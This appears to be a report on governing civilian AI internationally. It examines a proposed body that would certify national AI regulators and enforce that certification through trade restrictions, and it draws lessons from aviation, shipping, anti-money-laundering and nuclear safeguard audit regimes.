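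The data centre licence also fails to cover some training runs large enough for the model to need a licence. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so 900 of them running at 40% of that speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 32 days. The developer would need a licence for the model, but the data centre would be too small to need one, so its operator would have no duty to report the run. Trager and colleagues note that measuring a facility's total computing speed may be better than counting its chips. This would at least stop the gap from widening as chips get faster.

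### Trade restrictions as the penalty

The IAIO could not punish anyone itself, so participating states would enforce its certification through their trade laws. A state would admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in their supply chains held a certificate. It could also refuse to export specialised chips and models to uncertified states. A certificate would be necessary for buying chips but would not guarantee a sale, so the United States could still refuse to sell them to a certified rival.

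Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, considers it an advantage that this requires no treaty. States dislike handing over binding authority, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) acknowledged when it proposed a different organisation with the same name. The drawback is that a state could leave just by changing its own trade law.

Trager and colleagues cite some evidence that trade penalties work. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This may be partly because states probably attach such enforcement to agreements they already take seriously. For AI, the export restrictions would also have to work better than current ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls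 are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American enforcement as leaky and undermined by smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places.

### Why enforcement becomes the default

Harack distinguishes a basic version of the scheme, in which each participating state chooses whether to restrict trade, from a strong version, in which a state must put the restrictions into law before it can be certified. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, leans towards the strong version, making an import ban one of the standards and an export ban a possible addition.

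In a hypothetical example that illustrates the difference, four certified states have 90% of the world market for AI products: Eastland has 40%, Southland 20%, and Northland and Westland 15% each. Uncertified states have the other 10%. Certified and uncertified states do not trade in AI with each other unless a member breaks this rule.

In the basic version, Northland loses access to 10% of the world market if it bans trade with uncertified states, while most of the safety benefit goes to other countries. It would do better to keep trading and let the others impose bans. The other members can reason the same way, so there may be few bans. This is the usual free-rider problem in enforcing international agreements.

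In the strong version, Northland has to give up its certificate to keep trading with uncertified states. It would keep access to their 10% of the market but lose access to the other members' 75%. Northland now loses less by enforcing the rules, and a state that wants to escape them has to get the other members to change them.

The same incentive can also lead states to leave. If Eastland leaves, the uncertified share of the market rises from 10% to 50%. Outside its borders, Northland can now reach 35% of the world market by staying or 50% by leaving, so it leaves. Southland can then reach only Westland's 15% by staying, or 65% by leaving, so it leaves too. If Westland had left first instead, Northland could have reached 60% by staying and 25% by leaving, so it would have stayed.

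Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade that reduces the strong version to the basic one or ends the agreement altogether. In the basic version, Northland could resume trade with Eastland and keep its certificate. The example also suggests that Eastland could use the threat of leaving to get its way. It would at first lose access to 50% of the market and gain access to 10%, but if everyone followed, it could reach all of the 60% outside its borders. The other members might therefore let it weaken a standard rather than test the threat. Real governments would care about more than market share, and some might stay for the sake of safety.

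### How Northland loses its certificate

Suppose the IAIO finds that Northland's statutes meet the standard, but that its regulator knowingly allowed the country's largest developer to train a model without a licence. The IAIO gives Northland time to correct this, but Northland does nothing, so the IAIO withdraws the country's certificate.

The other members' trade laws now take effect. A software company in Southland has built a diagnostic tool for hospitals on a Northland model, so it must switch to another model or stop selling the tool in certified markets. Northland's data centres cannot buy new chips from members, but they can keep training models on the chips they have, so this part of the penalty will take years to have much effect.

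Northland's second-largest developer has every licence it needs, but it loses the same markets. This is unfair to the company, but it puts pressure on the government by giving a law-abiding firm a strong reason to demand that the regulator do its job. The company could also train its next model in Southland and sell that abroad, because the import rule depends on where a developer trained its AI. Northland would then lose investment. The developer that broke the rules could train in Southland too, provided that Southland's regulator gave it a licence.

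Trager and colleagues do not settle what happens to models that Northland's companies trained before Northland lost its certificate. If other states banned these models immediately, many innocent customers would lose a service with little warning. If they remained legal, Northland might feel few effects until the models became obsolete. A transition period of a few months might be a reasonable compromise, with an exception for any model that the IAIO's findings call into question.

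### Monitoring for states that lack capacity

Northland could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms. The proposal offers this option mainly to states that cannot afford a technical agency or cannot protect sensitive data. The IAIO would check the companies, and the home state would impose any penalties. Outside monitoring could also reassure trading partners. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift-inspection company. He doubted that people would put as much trust in a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift.

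This would help Northland only if its government were willing to act on the results. The proposal requires a credible link between the IAIO's monitoring and the state's penalties. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would certify a state partly on the basis of inspections it carried out itself. The proposal would put certification and monitoring in separate parts of the organisation, but both would answer to the same board. Other members should probably repeat some of the IAIO's inspections.

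A stricter option would make trade conditional on letting the IAIO, or a leading state, monitor individual firms. According to the proposal, this would probably be controversial because it would extend one state's laws into another's territory. It might also weaken the IAIO by making an ordinary certificate worth less.

### Technical secrets and the board

The IAIO would leave inspections to national agencies to keep developers' secrets from foreign inspectors, with the agencies acting as a "firewall" between the developers and the international staff. States with frontier developers would presumably not use the IAIO's monitoring service, so their most valuable secrets would remain within their borders.

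The standards themselves could still reveal something about a developer's work. If a developer found an algorithm that needed a tenth of the usual computation, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could do what had previously taken 10²⁴, and the IAIO ought to lower its threshold. But the developer's home state might not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate such gains from a model's training computation and test results without seeing the algorithm. States could also brief a few IAIO staff in confidence, as they do with intelligence for the IAEA, or recommend a standard without giving the reason. Trager and colleagues admit that these measures would not fully solve the problem.

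The claim that national inspection limits leaks is plausible, but the firewall would also keep evidence of violations from the IAIO. An optional part of the proposal would help by letting the IAIO track where AI chips are and who owns them, and compare that information with a state's account of its industry.

The board would have to satisfy both the states that lead in AI and the other states affected by it. The proposal would reserve seats for whichever states are most advanced in AI at the time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Other states, technical experts and civil society groups would also have seats. The IAIO could be a UN body, an independent non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership. A private body would be quicker to set up but would have more difficulty establishing legitimacy. In any of these forms, the board could elect the staff who issue certificates,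 and leading states on the board might not choose people who seemed likely to decertify them.

### Rivalry between the leading states

Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear proliferation. They propose starting with a few willing states and expanding. This would be easier to negotiate, but the market example suggests that founders could lose more market access than they gain. If Eastland and Southland founded the scheme alone, Eastland would gain secure access to 20% of the world market and give up 40%. Founders would need to accept some losses or wait until more states had joined before making the bans compulsory. The proposal does allow for a lead time.

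They also hoped that a global summit would start a process to settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain hosted a summit in November 2023, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the summit's binding commitment as a promise to meet again, and argues that rivalry between great powers reduces ambitious proposals to minimal pledges. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports a similar view from Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, who think rivalry, weak institutions and private control of data on models' capabilities will block meaningful coordination until there is a cross-border crisis. The IAIO proposal addresses weak institutions by using national trade laws, but it does much less to address rivalry.

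American chip policy has not moved towards certification. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for access to advanced chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), almost no restrictions applied to a small set of close allies, so access depended more on a state's relationship with Washington than on the quality of its AI regulator. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule. Rules from January 2026 would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that this could mean as many as 2 million chips. A government that uses chips in bilateral bargains would have less freedom to do so if it promised to sell only to certified states.

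Some later proposals assume a narrower coalition or no central organisation. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that the United States focus on domestic rules for now, and predicts that private governance bodies will work across borders more easily than governments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions, an outcome Trager and colleagues consider compatible with their proposal.

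### Tracing AI through supply chains

The import rule would be hard to apply because so many products involve AI somewhere in their development. A car might contain parts from 20 suppliers, each of which used three AI tools. The importer would then need 60 correct statements about where developers trained those tools. If each statement had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 60 were correct would be only 55%. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods. It points to techniques for marking digital files and to the timber industry, where auditors follow certified wood from the forest to the shop, but software is much easier to copy than wood.

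A narrower rule that covers only local businesses' use of AI might work better. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, argue that most states can regulate local businesses that deploy AI, even though only a handful can enforce their rules against powerful developers abroad. Southland could therefore require its banks and hospitals to name the models they use, but exempt AI used to design imported cars.

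In Belfield's later version, an international agency would monitor and certify national regulatory regimes, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar uncertified states from importing advanced chips. Chip production is more concentrated than production of the nuclear-related goods under comparable export controls, each of which has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Serial numbers, a registry and random audits would also make chips much easier to police than software. The agreement would give members less leverage over a state that makes its own chips or already has enough.

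### Trade law

Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions are at first sight compatible with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, although it is debatable how far those rules cover AI. WTO agreements allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They also let a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security. The agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

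A restriction may have to pass a necessity test, in which a WTO panel would consider the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. "International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" argues that its scheme would probably pass if it effectively reduced risks, but acknowledges that the result depends on the scheme's design and that panels have applied the test inconsistently.

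The availability of alternatives looks like the weakest point. Northland could argue that its law-abiding developer should be able to prove its safety individually. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes such a system, in which governments license private regulators and a company gains access to several countries by complying with one of these regulators. The IAIO could also monitor firms, so a panel might ask why it could not monitor this one. Southland could reply that no audit of a single company can replace a working regulator with the power to stop a dangerous release. Letting companies from uncertified states apply individually would make the scheme easier to defend in law, but would reduce some of the pressure on their governments.

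### Military AI

The proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues exclude it because private companies lead the field (in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the US government) and because arms control is slow and often fails. They also expect civilian rules to improve military systems indirectly, because armed forces use civilian technology, and to provide experience for later agreements.

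The exclusion nevertheless creates a loophole. Northland could place its largest developer's next training run under the defence ministry, and the run would need no licence under the IAIO's standards. If the company later sold a civilian version of the model, regulators would see it only after training. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, expect advanced AI to have substantial civilian and military uses, which makes the boundary between them harder to maintain. The IAIO could require a licence before any military model entered civilian use, but it still could not regulate the dangers of developing it.

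### Access for poorer states

A state with no frontier developers sells few AI products, so other states' import bans would do it little harm. Export bans would hurt it more, because its businesses could lose the foreign chips and models they use. The state might have to build a regulator for an industry it does not have, which can be expensive. Hacker and colleagues report that Britain had earmarked €116 million for its AI Safety Institute, and the EU €46.5 million for its AI Office.

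Trager and colleagues expect developing states to join at low cost, with the IAIO helping them with training and monitoring. They also want the IAIO or another organisation to share safe AI technology and its benefits. If a state has no large data centres or developers to license, a short statute and occasional checks may well be enough for certification. In the strong version, the state must also stop importing AI from uncertified countries. If China stayed outside, a state that relied on Chinese models would have to give them up, and help with monitoring would not replace them.

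## How aviation, shipping and finance audit national regulators

The proposed International AI Organization would copy an arrangement already used in civil aviation, merchant shipping and anti-money-laundering. In all three fields, an international body audits states, and other governments or private firms impose most of the consequences when a state fails. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the aviation and money-laundering bodies as precedents for an organisation that would set AI standards and possibly monitor compliance. Aviation audits have detailed published results, so they best show what an audit of a regulator can measure.

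### What aviation auditors score

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. It began auditing them in 1999, after a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and the 1990s. By January 2025 it had audited 187 of them, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic, according to ICAO. The auditors examine the government authority that is supposed to inspect airlines and airports, not the airlines and airports themselves.

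An audit covers eight parts of a state's oversight system. Five concern what the state has set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a funded authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance. The other three concern what the authority does with them, which is to license, to keep watch on licence holders, and to get safety problems fixed. For audits from 2022 to 2024 the auditors worked from a bank of 790 questions, as ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains. They leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. The score is then

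effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

If 700 questions apply to Northland, the invented member state from earlier sections, and auditors find 490 of them satisfactory, Northland scores 70%. A question counts as unsatisfactory when auditors cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, so the burden of proof is on the state.

Each question has the same weight, so Northland's score rises as much when it tidies its training records as when it starts to act on a serious hazard. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating separate scores for the three practical elements and for the "priority" questions that matter most for operational safety. Between audits, it can send a state a mandatory information request and record a finding against the state if the reply is late, unclear or incomplete. An AI body with the same power could ask Northland's regulator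 what it did about each auditor's report, and record a finding if the regulator didn't reply.

The average score of 159 states rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. In July 2026 ICAO put the average for 2025 at 69%. The gains over the decade were uneven:

| Part of the oversight system | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
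| Authority and its functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores in the first five rows rose by 9.6 points on average, and those in the last three by 3.7. Audits seem to be better at getting states to pass regulations and hire staff than at getting the regulator to act on what those staff find. The regional figures show that a review of statutes alone would be misleading. In 2024, states in West and Central Africa averaged 82.6% on aviation law, almost level with the 84.5% of Europe and the North Atlantic. On resolving safety problems, they averaged 35.7%, about half the European figure of 70.5%.

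It is harder to say how much of the improvement the audits caused. ICAO compared successive audits of the same state and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes this as a sign that the programme works, but scores fell in 44% of cases, which is a lot for a programme meant to raise them. Some of the rises may also come from states that had an unusually bad first audit.

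ICAO also compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number expected if the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number has fallen well below that projection. In 2025 there were four fatal accidents in 38 million flights. ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures also contributed. Because it has audited nearly every state, there is no unaudited group for comparison, so the accident record is consistent with the audits being useful but cannot show how much they helped.

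### What a "significant safety concern" triggers

A low score has no automatic consequence. A more serious finding is a *significant safety concern*, which the press usually calls a red flag. ICAO issues one when a state lets an airline or other approval holder keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The finding is about the regulator and does not necessarily mean that any particular airline is unsafe.

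ICAO then sends the full technical details to every member state and marks the concern on its public website. The audited state must report regularly on its progress. Other governments use the evidence to decide for themselves whether to restrict that state's airlines, and ICAO does not ground any aircraft itself.

### How American ratings add force

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself instead of waiting for ICAO's findings. It sends assessors to any country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or have a code-share with an American airline, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number. The FAA rates the country, not its individual airlines, against ICAO's eight elements, as its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* sets out. A foreign regulator therefore has to meet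 the international standard rather than American regulations.

The FAA gives each authority it assesses one of two ratings. Category 1 means the authority meets ICAO standards. Category 2 means it does not, and the country's airlines may keep their existing American routes but not open new ones. The rating applies to all of the country's airlines, good or bad, much as a lost AI certificate would shut Northland's law-abiding developer out of foreign markets. The FAA publishes every rating, and other governments, the industry and travellers use them. FAA (2019) announced a downgrade for Malaysia, which was back in Category 1 by April 2025. Bangladesh was in Category 2 at that date, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

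Barring badly supervised airlines works without any treaty on enforcement, and it avoids the free-rider problem that the International AI Organization faces. A government that imposes a ban protects people on its own territory, whatever other governments do. It also shields its own airlines from a competitor, so it has little reason to leave enforcement to others.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand had already been in Category 2 once, in 1996, but recovered within a year. It kept its good rating through reassessments in 2001 and 2008. But its airlines then expanded faster than its regulator could manage, as Thai officials admitted in Wings Magazine's *Thailand's aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (2015).

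ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, and the country scored 33.53%, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT*. ICAO warned Thailand in March, then red-flagged it after 90 days passed without the necessary improvements, as JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) reported. Thai Airways protested that its own safety standards were among the highest. That may have been true, but the audit assessed Thailand's regulator rather than its airlines.

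Thai airlines could continue their routine flights but could not add international routes. This was expensive for a fast-growing industry, most of all in China, Japan and South Korea. The National's *Thai airlines to boost flights after removal of safety concerns* reported that these markets were reopening two years later.

The FAA reassessed Thailand in July 2015 and moved it to Category 2 in December (AviationPros, *FAA Announces Revised Safety Rating for the Kingdom of Thailand*, 2015). The reasons included a shortage of technical officers and problems in certifying the transport of hazardous goods (VnExpress, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*). The immediate damage was small because Thai Airways had dropped its last American route in October (ch-aviation, 2015), so there was no service to freeze. In *FAA has downgraded Thailand's aviation safety rating to Category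 2*, a note from a Thai bank's research centre, Srisamran and Kantaumong (2015) expected a limited impact on the country's aviation.

After ICAO issued the red flag, a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), set out to re-examine the country's airlines and issue new operating certificates to those that passed. It lacked the expertise to do this alone. From April 2016 the advisory arm of the British regulator had staff in Thailand to help, as AviationPros reported, and CAAT (2017) also thanked experts from France, Japan and the European Union. ICAO lifted the flag in October 2017, when 11 airlines had their new certificates and others were still waiting.

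Thailand's score at that point was only 41.11%, far below the world average. ICAO had concluded that the immediate danger was over, but had not certified the regulator as good. The score reached 65.83% in 2019. In January 2022 it dropped from 66.08% to 61.60% only because ICAO had changed its questions.

American approval took much longer. Thailand had hoped to regain Category 1 by 2018, but the successful reassessment began only in November 2024. It produced 36 findings, and the FAA restored the rating on 22 April 2025 after a final check in March, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). Later that year, an ICAO audit gave Thailand a preliminary score of 91.35%, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Thailand scores high in ICAO aviation safety audit*. The score covers only CAAT's areas of responsibility, so it excludes accident investigation,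 the weakest area worldwide.

Thailand cleared the flag in 28 months but took more than nine years to reverse the American downgrade. The simplest explanation is that the flag hurt Thai airlines more, because it blocked growth in the markets they most wanted, while the downgrade closed a market that none of them was serving. Category 1 may also have been harder to earn, since it requires compliance with the standards and not just the removal of an urgent risk. One country's history is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

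It is also unclear how much Thailand gained from the upgrade. No airline was flying between Thailand and the United States when the FAA announced it (ch-aviation, 2025). United Airlines opened a Los Angeles to Bangkok service in October 2025, and CAAT (2025) presented this as a sign of renewed confidence. But Category 2 restricts Thai airlines and their code-shares, so it had not stopped an American airline from flying the route itself.

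### Shipping: weak audits and strong port inspections

A merchant ship is subject to the laws of the state whose flag it flies, and the owner can choose the flag. Many owners register in a country they have no other connection to, often for lower taxes, cheaper crews or a more lenient regulator. Critics call such registrations *flags of convenience*. The registers of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are the three largest. A register earns fees from each ship, so it has a reason not to drive owners away with strict inspections. Many flag states leave the technical surveys to private classification societies.

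The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has required its member states to undergo audits since 2016, roughly every seven years. The audits check how well a state carries out its duties towards the ships on its register, the foreign ships in its ports, and its coast. But IMO gives states no public score and keeps no list of lax registers, so shipowners, insurers and cargo owners who want to avoid such registers learn little from the audits.

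Port inspections are the stronger check. A state may inspect a foreign ship that calls at one of its ports and detain it until the owner repairs dangerous defects. Since one lenient port could undercut the others, maritime authorities have formed regional groups that share inspection results. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding covers Europe and the North Atlantic, and a similar group based in Tokyo covers the Asia-Pacific. In the early 2020s, inspectors in the Paris group detained ships in roughly 3% to 4% of inspections. Inspectors choose ships that look risky, so this rate does not measure the share of all ships that are unsafe.

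These groups rank flags by their detention record over several years. Ships under a low-ranked flag get more inspections, and a ship with repeated detentions can lose access to the region's ports. Owners therefore have a commercial reason to choose a well-ranked flag, and registers have to improve to keep their customers. Port inspections also check the flag state's work, because inspectors examine the ship rather than the paperwork of the authority that passed it.

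An AI regulator could do something similar by testing foreign models that companies offer in its market. If models from Northland repeatedly failed tests that Northland's regulator said they had passed, other states would have good evidence against the regulator without visiting it. But a ship has to enter port to unload, while a model can reach users over the internet from a country that never agreed to any inspection. Tests of a released model would also reveal little about security at the developer's offices, and nothing about a more dangerous model that the developer was using internally.

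### Finance: two scores and a grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, scores states separately on their laws and their results. Assessors, mostly officials from other governments, first grade the state's laws and institutions against 40 recommendations. They then grade its effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities convict money launderers and confiscate their money. A state that has a good statute but never uses it can therefore pass the first part but not the second.

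Countries get much better grades for their laws than for their results. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), the FATF found that about three-quarters of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from about a third in 2012. About half had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but fewer than one in ten were effective at doing so. ICAO's figures are also higher for law (78%) than for resolving safety problems (57%). The gap in finance may be the better guide for AI, because money launderers hide what they do, as a developer with an unlicensed training run would.

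The FATF puts states with serious weaknesses on its *grey list*, formally the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Each state agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF representatives visit before the state is taken off the list. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a *black list*, and the FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against them. It makes no such request for grey-listed states, but banks decide on their own to ask more questions about transfers, take longer to process them, or drop customers who are no longer worth the extra work.

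Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold made the best-known estimate of that cost in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries are often listed when they are already in political or financial trouble. Kida and Paetzold control for many such factors but cannot rule out that investors were leaving for other reasons, though even half the estimated loss would be enough to concern a finance minister.

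### Box-ticking, unequal treatment and harm to poor states

The most common complaint is that states learn to pass the audit instead of supervising better. Some ICAO scores have risen steeply in recent years. Nigeria's went from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). In a paper presented to other Asian regulators, Thailand (2026) credits its own rise to systematic preparation for the audit and recommends the method to them. Preparation can mean hiring inspectors and fixing real defects, or having the right document ready for each question, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

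ICAO has tried to address this by giving more than 110 of its auditors a course on how to tell whether a safety process exists only formally or makes a difference in practice (*USOAP Insight*, 2026). The FATF's second score has the same purpose. Neither removes the problem, but faking a record of prosecutions or grounded aircraft is harder than copying another country's regulations.

Audit results also go out of date. ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025, and states postponed another seven. Even if each of the 20 had been a full audit of a different state, auditing all 193 members at that rate would take almost ten years. ICAO is still considering whether old results should expire. Some aviation scores may therefore describe a regulator that has since improved or deteriorated, and a ten-year-old finding about an AI regulator would be almost useless.

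Critics also object that powerful states judge weak ones. The FAA can close the American market to Thai airlines, and Thailand has no comparable power over the FAA. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on the grey list. The FATF can reply that listing depends on the number and seriousness of a country's failures, and that American grades in most other areas were good. It has also listed several of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. The FAA applies an international standard and has promised more contact with foreign regulators before and after its assessments (FAA, 2022). These replies address bias in the grading, but a penalty based on market access still hurts most when a large economy imposes it on a small one.

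The most serious of these criticisms is that the penalties harm poor states. A country may fail an audit because it cannot pay inspectors enough to keep them, and the penalty then takes away income it could have used to pay them. When a regulator fails, the penalty can also hurt ordinary exporters and families who depend on money from relatives abroad. The FATF has responded by giving the least developed countries lower priority for listing, unless they pose a significant risk.

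ICAO allows a state without enough specialists to delegate some oversight tasks to a regional organisation that it shares with its neighbours. The state remains responsible, and it still needs staff who can understand what the regional body tells them. ICAO has begun to assess these organisations too, so that states know how far to trust them. In October 2024 it completed the first assessment under the revised programme, which covered a body that serves East Africa. But assessment is voluntary, and the regional bodies have to pay for it. Several small countries with no frontier developers could share an AI regulator in the same way, for much less than a separate institute in each would cost.

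### What made states respond, and what AI has in common

Thailand acted because the red flag was public, it blocked something that Thai companies wanted, and there was a definite way to remove it. The grey list has all three features. IMO's audits are not publicized and carry no penalty, which is probably why port inspections do more to discipline flag states. Being able to borrow experts from other regulators also helped Thailand, because a penalty gives a government a reason to improve but not the skills to inspect an airline.

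AI offers at least as much leverage. Developers need chips that come from very few suppliers, and they want to sell in the large American, European and Chinese markets. A state could put conditions on access to either the chips or its market to punish bad regulation elsewhere, without waiting for everyone to agree.

But countries have less incentive to use that leverage than they do in aviation. When the United States bars a badly supervised airline from starting new flights, it protects people at American airports from those flights. If Southland refuses to import Northland's models, a dangerous model in Northland can still help someone attack Southland's computers. The ban only helps if it persuades Northland to change, which may take years and requires other countries to join in. In this respect AI is closer to money laundering than to aviation, but much of the pressure on countries over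 money laundering came from banks that feared being penalized themselves, and AI importers currently have no such fear.

Auditors of AI regulators would also have no settled standard to apply. ICAO did not publish a successor to its 2020 audit questions until the end of 2024, and a third of its members still struggle to update their own rules in time. AI training is becoming more efficient so quickly that a compute threshold in the first edition of an AI question bank would probably be badly wrong before the second edition appeared. Ho and colleagues identify this pace and the difficulty of giving states a reason to join as the main obstacles to an AI governance organisation. Its auditors would do better to check whether a regulator can revise a threshold within weeks than whether its statute contains the right number.

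The three systems have worked best on states that needed access to foreign markets. Thailand wanted air routes to China and Japan, and grey-listed countries want foreign capital. The states with the most advanced AI developers also have the largest markets, and the United States has much of the control over chips. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. An AI version of these audits could probably discipline a medium-sized country with a weak regulator, but it would have much less effect on the United States or China.

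## When the national authority may itself be the violator: nuclear safeguards and anti-doping

Thailand's aviation regulator was short of inspectors, but the Thai government had nothing to gain from unsafe airlines. Some governments would gain a lot by breaking an AI agreement. If Northland's defence ministry secretly trained a prohibited model and the national regulator helped hide it, better training for the regulator's staff would not solve the problem, and auditors checking its files would see only what the regulator chose to put in them. The IAEA and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) have both dealt with states that cheated while their own authorities reported compliance.

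### Checking a state's nuclear accounts

The IAEA gets much of its information from the states it inspects. Each state with a safeguards agreement must keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material (IAEA, *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, 2008). Inspectors start from what the state declares, but they do not assume that the state is honest. *Overview of IAEA Guidelines for State Systems of Accounting for and Control* (Buechler, 1983) lists states as potential diverters of nuclear material, along with plant operators and individuals.

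The basic check is a material balance, which works like a bank reconciliation. For each part of a plant over a set period,

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant in Northland starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 140 kg. It should have 480 kg left. If its staff measure only 474 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for.

The missing 6 kg may be due to theft or measurement error. If the error in the whole balance has a standard deviation of 2 kg, an honest plant would show a shortfall this large only about once in 700 balances. If the standard deviation is 4 kg, it would do so about once in 15. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, ten times that amount. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which Nuclear Engineering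 International describes as important complements to the accounts.

A material balance can expose a thief or a careless operator, but a government that controls the books can falsify them. Northland could remove 8 kg and still report a closing stock of 480 kg. IAEA inspectors therefore take their own measurements. Suppose the plant keeps the 480 kg in 240 containers of 2 kg each, and Northland has replaced the contents of four with something of the same weight. If inspectors test 38 containers at random, they have a 50% chance of picking at least one of the four. For a 90% chance, they must test 105. Even a 50% chance might deter a government that expects serious consequences if inspectors catch it.

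### Regional inspectorates and inspection by rivals

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded in 1957, removes the national authority from much of this chain. Plant operators send their accounts to the European Commission, whose inspectors check them, and the Commission can penalise operators directly. The IAEA also makes its own checks, often jointly with Euratom. A government that wanted to falsify the accounts would have to deceive two international inspectorates. Few states outside the EU would give a regional body this much authority over their companies.

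Argentina and Brazil, two rivals that had developed nuclear technology outside full international safeguards, found a solution that required less integration. They began inspecting each other's facilities after a joint declaration in November 1990. The next year they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends each country's inspectors to the other's facilities. Both countries can enrich uranium. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* counts 77 nuclear facilities under regular ABACC inspection. By 2025 the agency had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, including over 350 without notice, according to Marzo (2025).

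A rival's inspectors have a motive that domestic ones lack, because their own country is in danger if they miss a violation. They also know the technology. But two rivals could decide to ignore each other's violations, which would leave every other country worse off. The IAEA guards against this in Argentina and Brazil. Under an agreement that took effect in March 1994, it applies full safeguards in both countries and carries out most inspections jointly with ABACC. Dias (2024) explains that the two countries brought the IAEA in so that the rest of the world could share their confidence. According to NTI, the IAEA would refer any violation it found to the UN Security Council.

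It is hard to tell how much credit ABACC deserves. Relations between Argentina and Brazil had already improved when they created it, and governments that wanted a bomb might never have agreed to the inspections. ABACC therefore suggests that mutual inspection can reassure rivals that have already decided to stop competing, but it is weaker evidence that inspection can end a race.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

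Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War in 1991, UN and IAEA inspectors with much wider powers discovered that it also had a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA had been visiting, in buildings its inspectors did not enter. The IAEA could still account for the enriched uranium that Iraq had declared.

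The inspectors had checked the accounts properly but missed the programme, because they had tested whether Iraq's declarations were correct and done little to test whether they were complete. The IAEA had a legal right to request "special inspections" at other locations, but it had not used it to look for secret facilities. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

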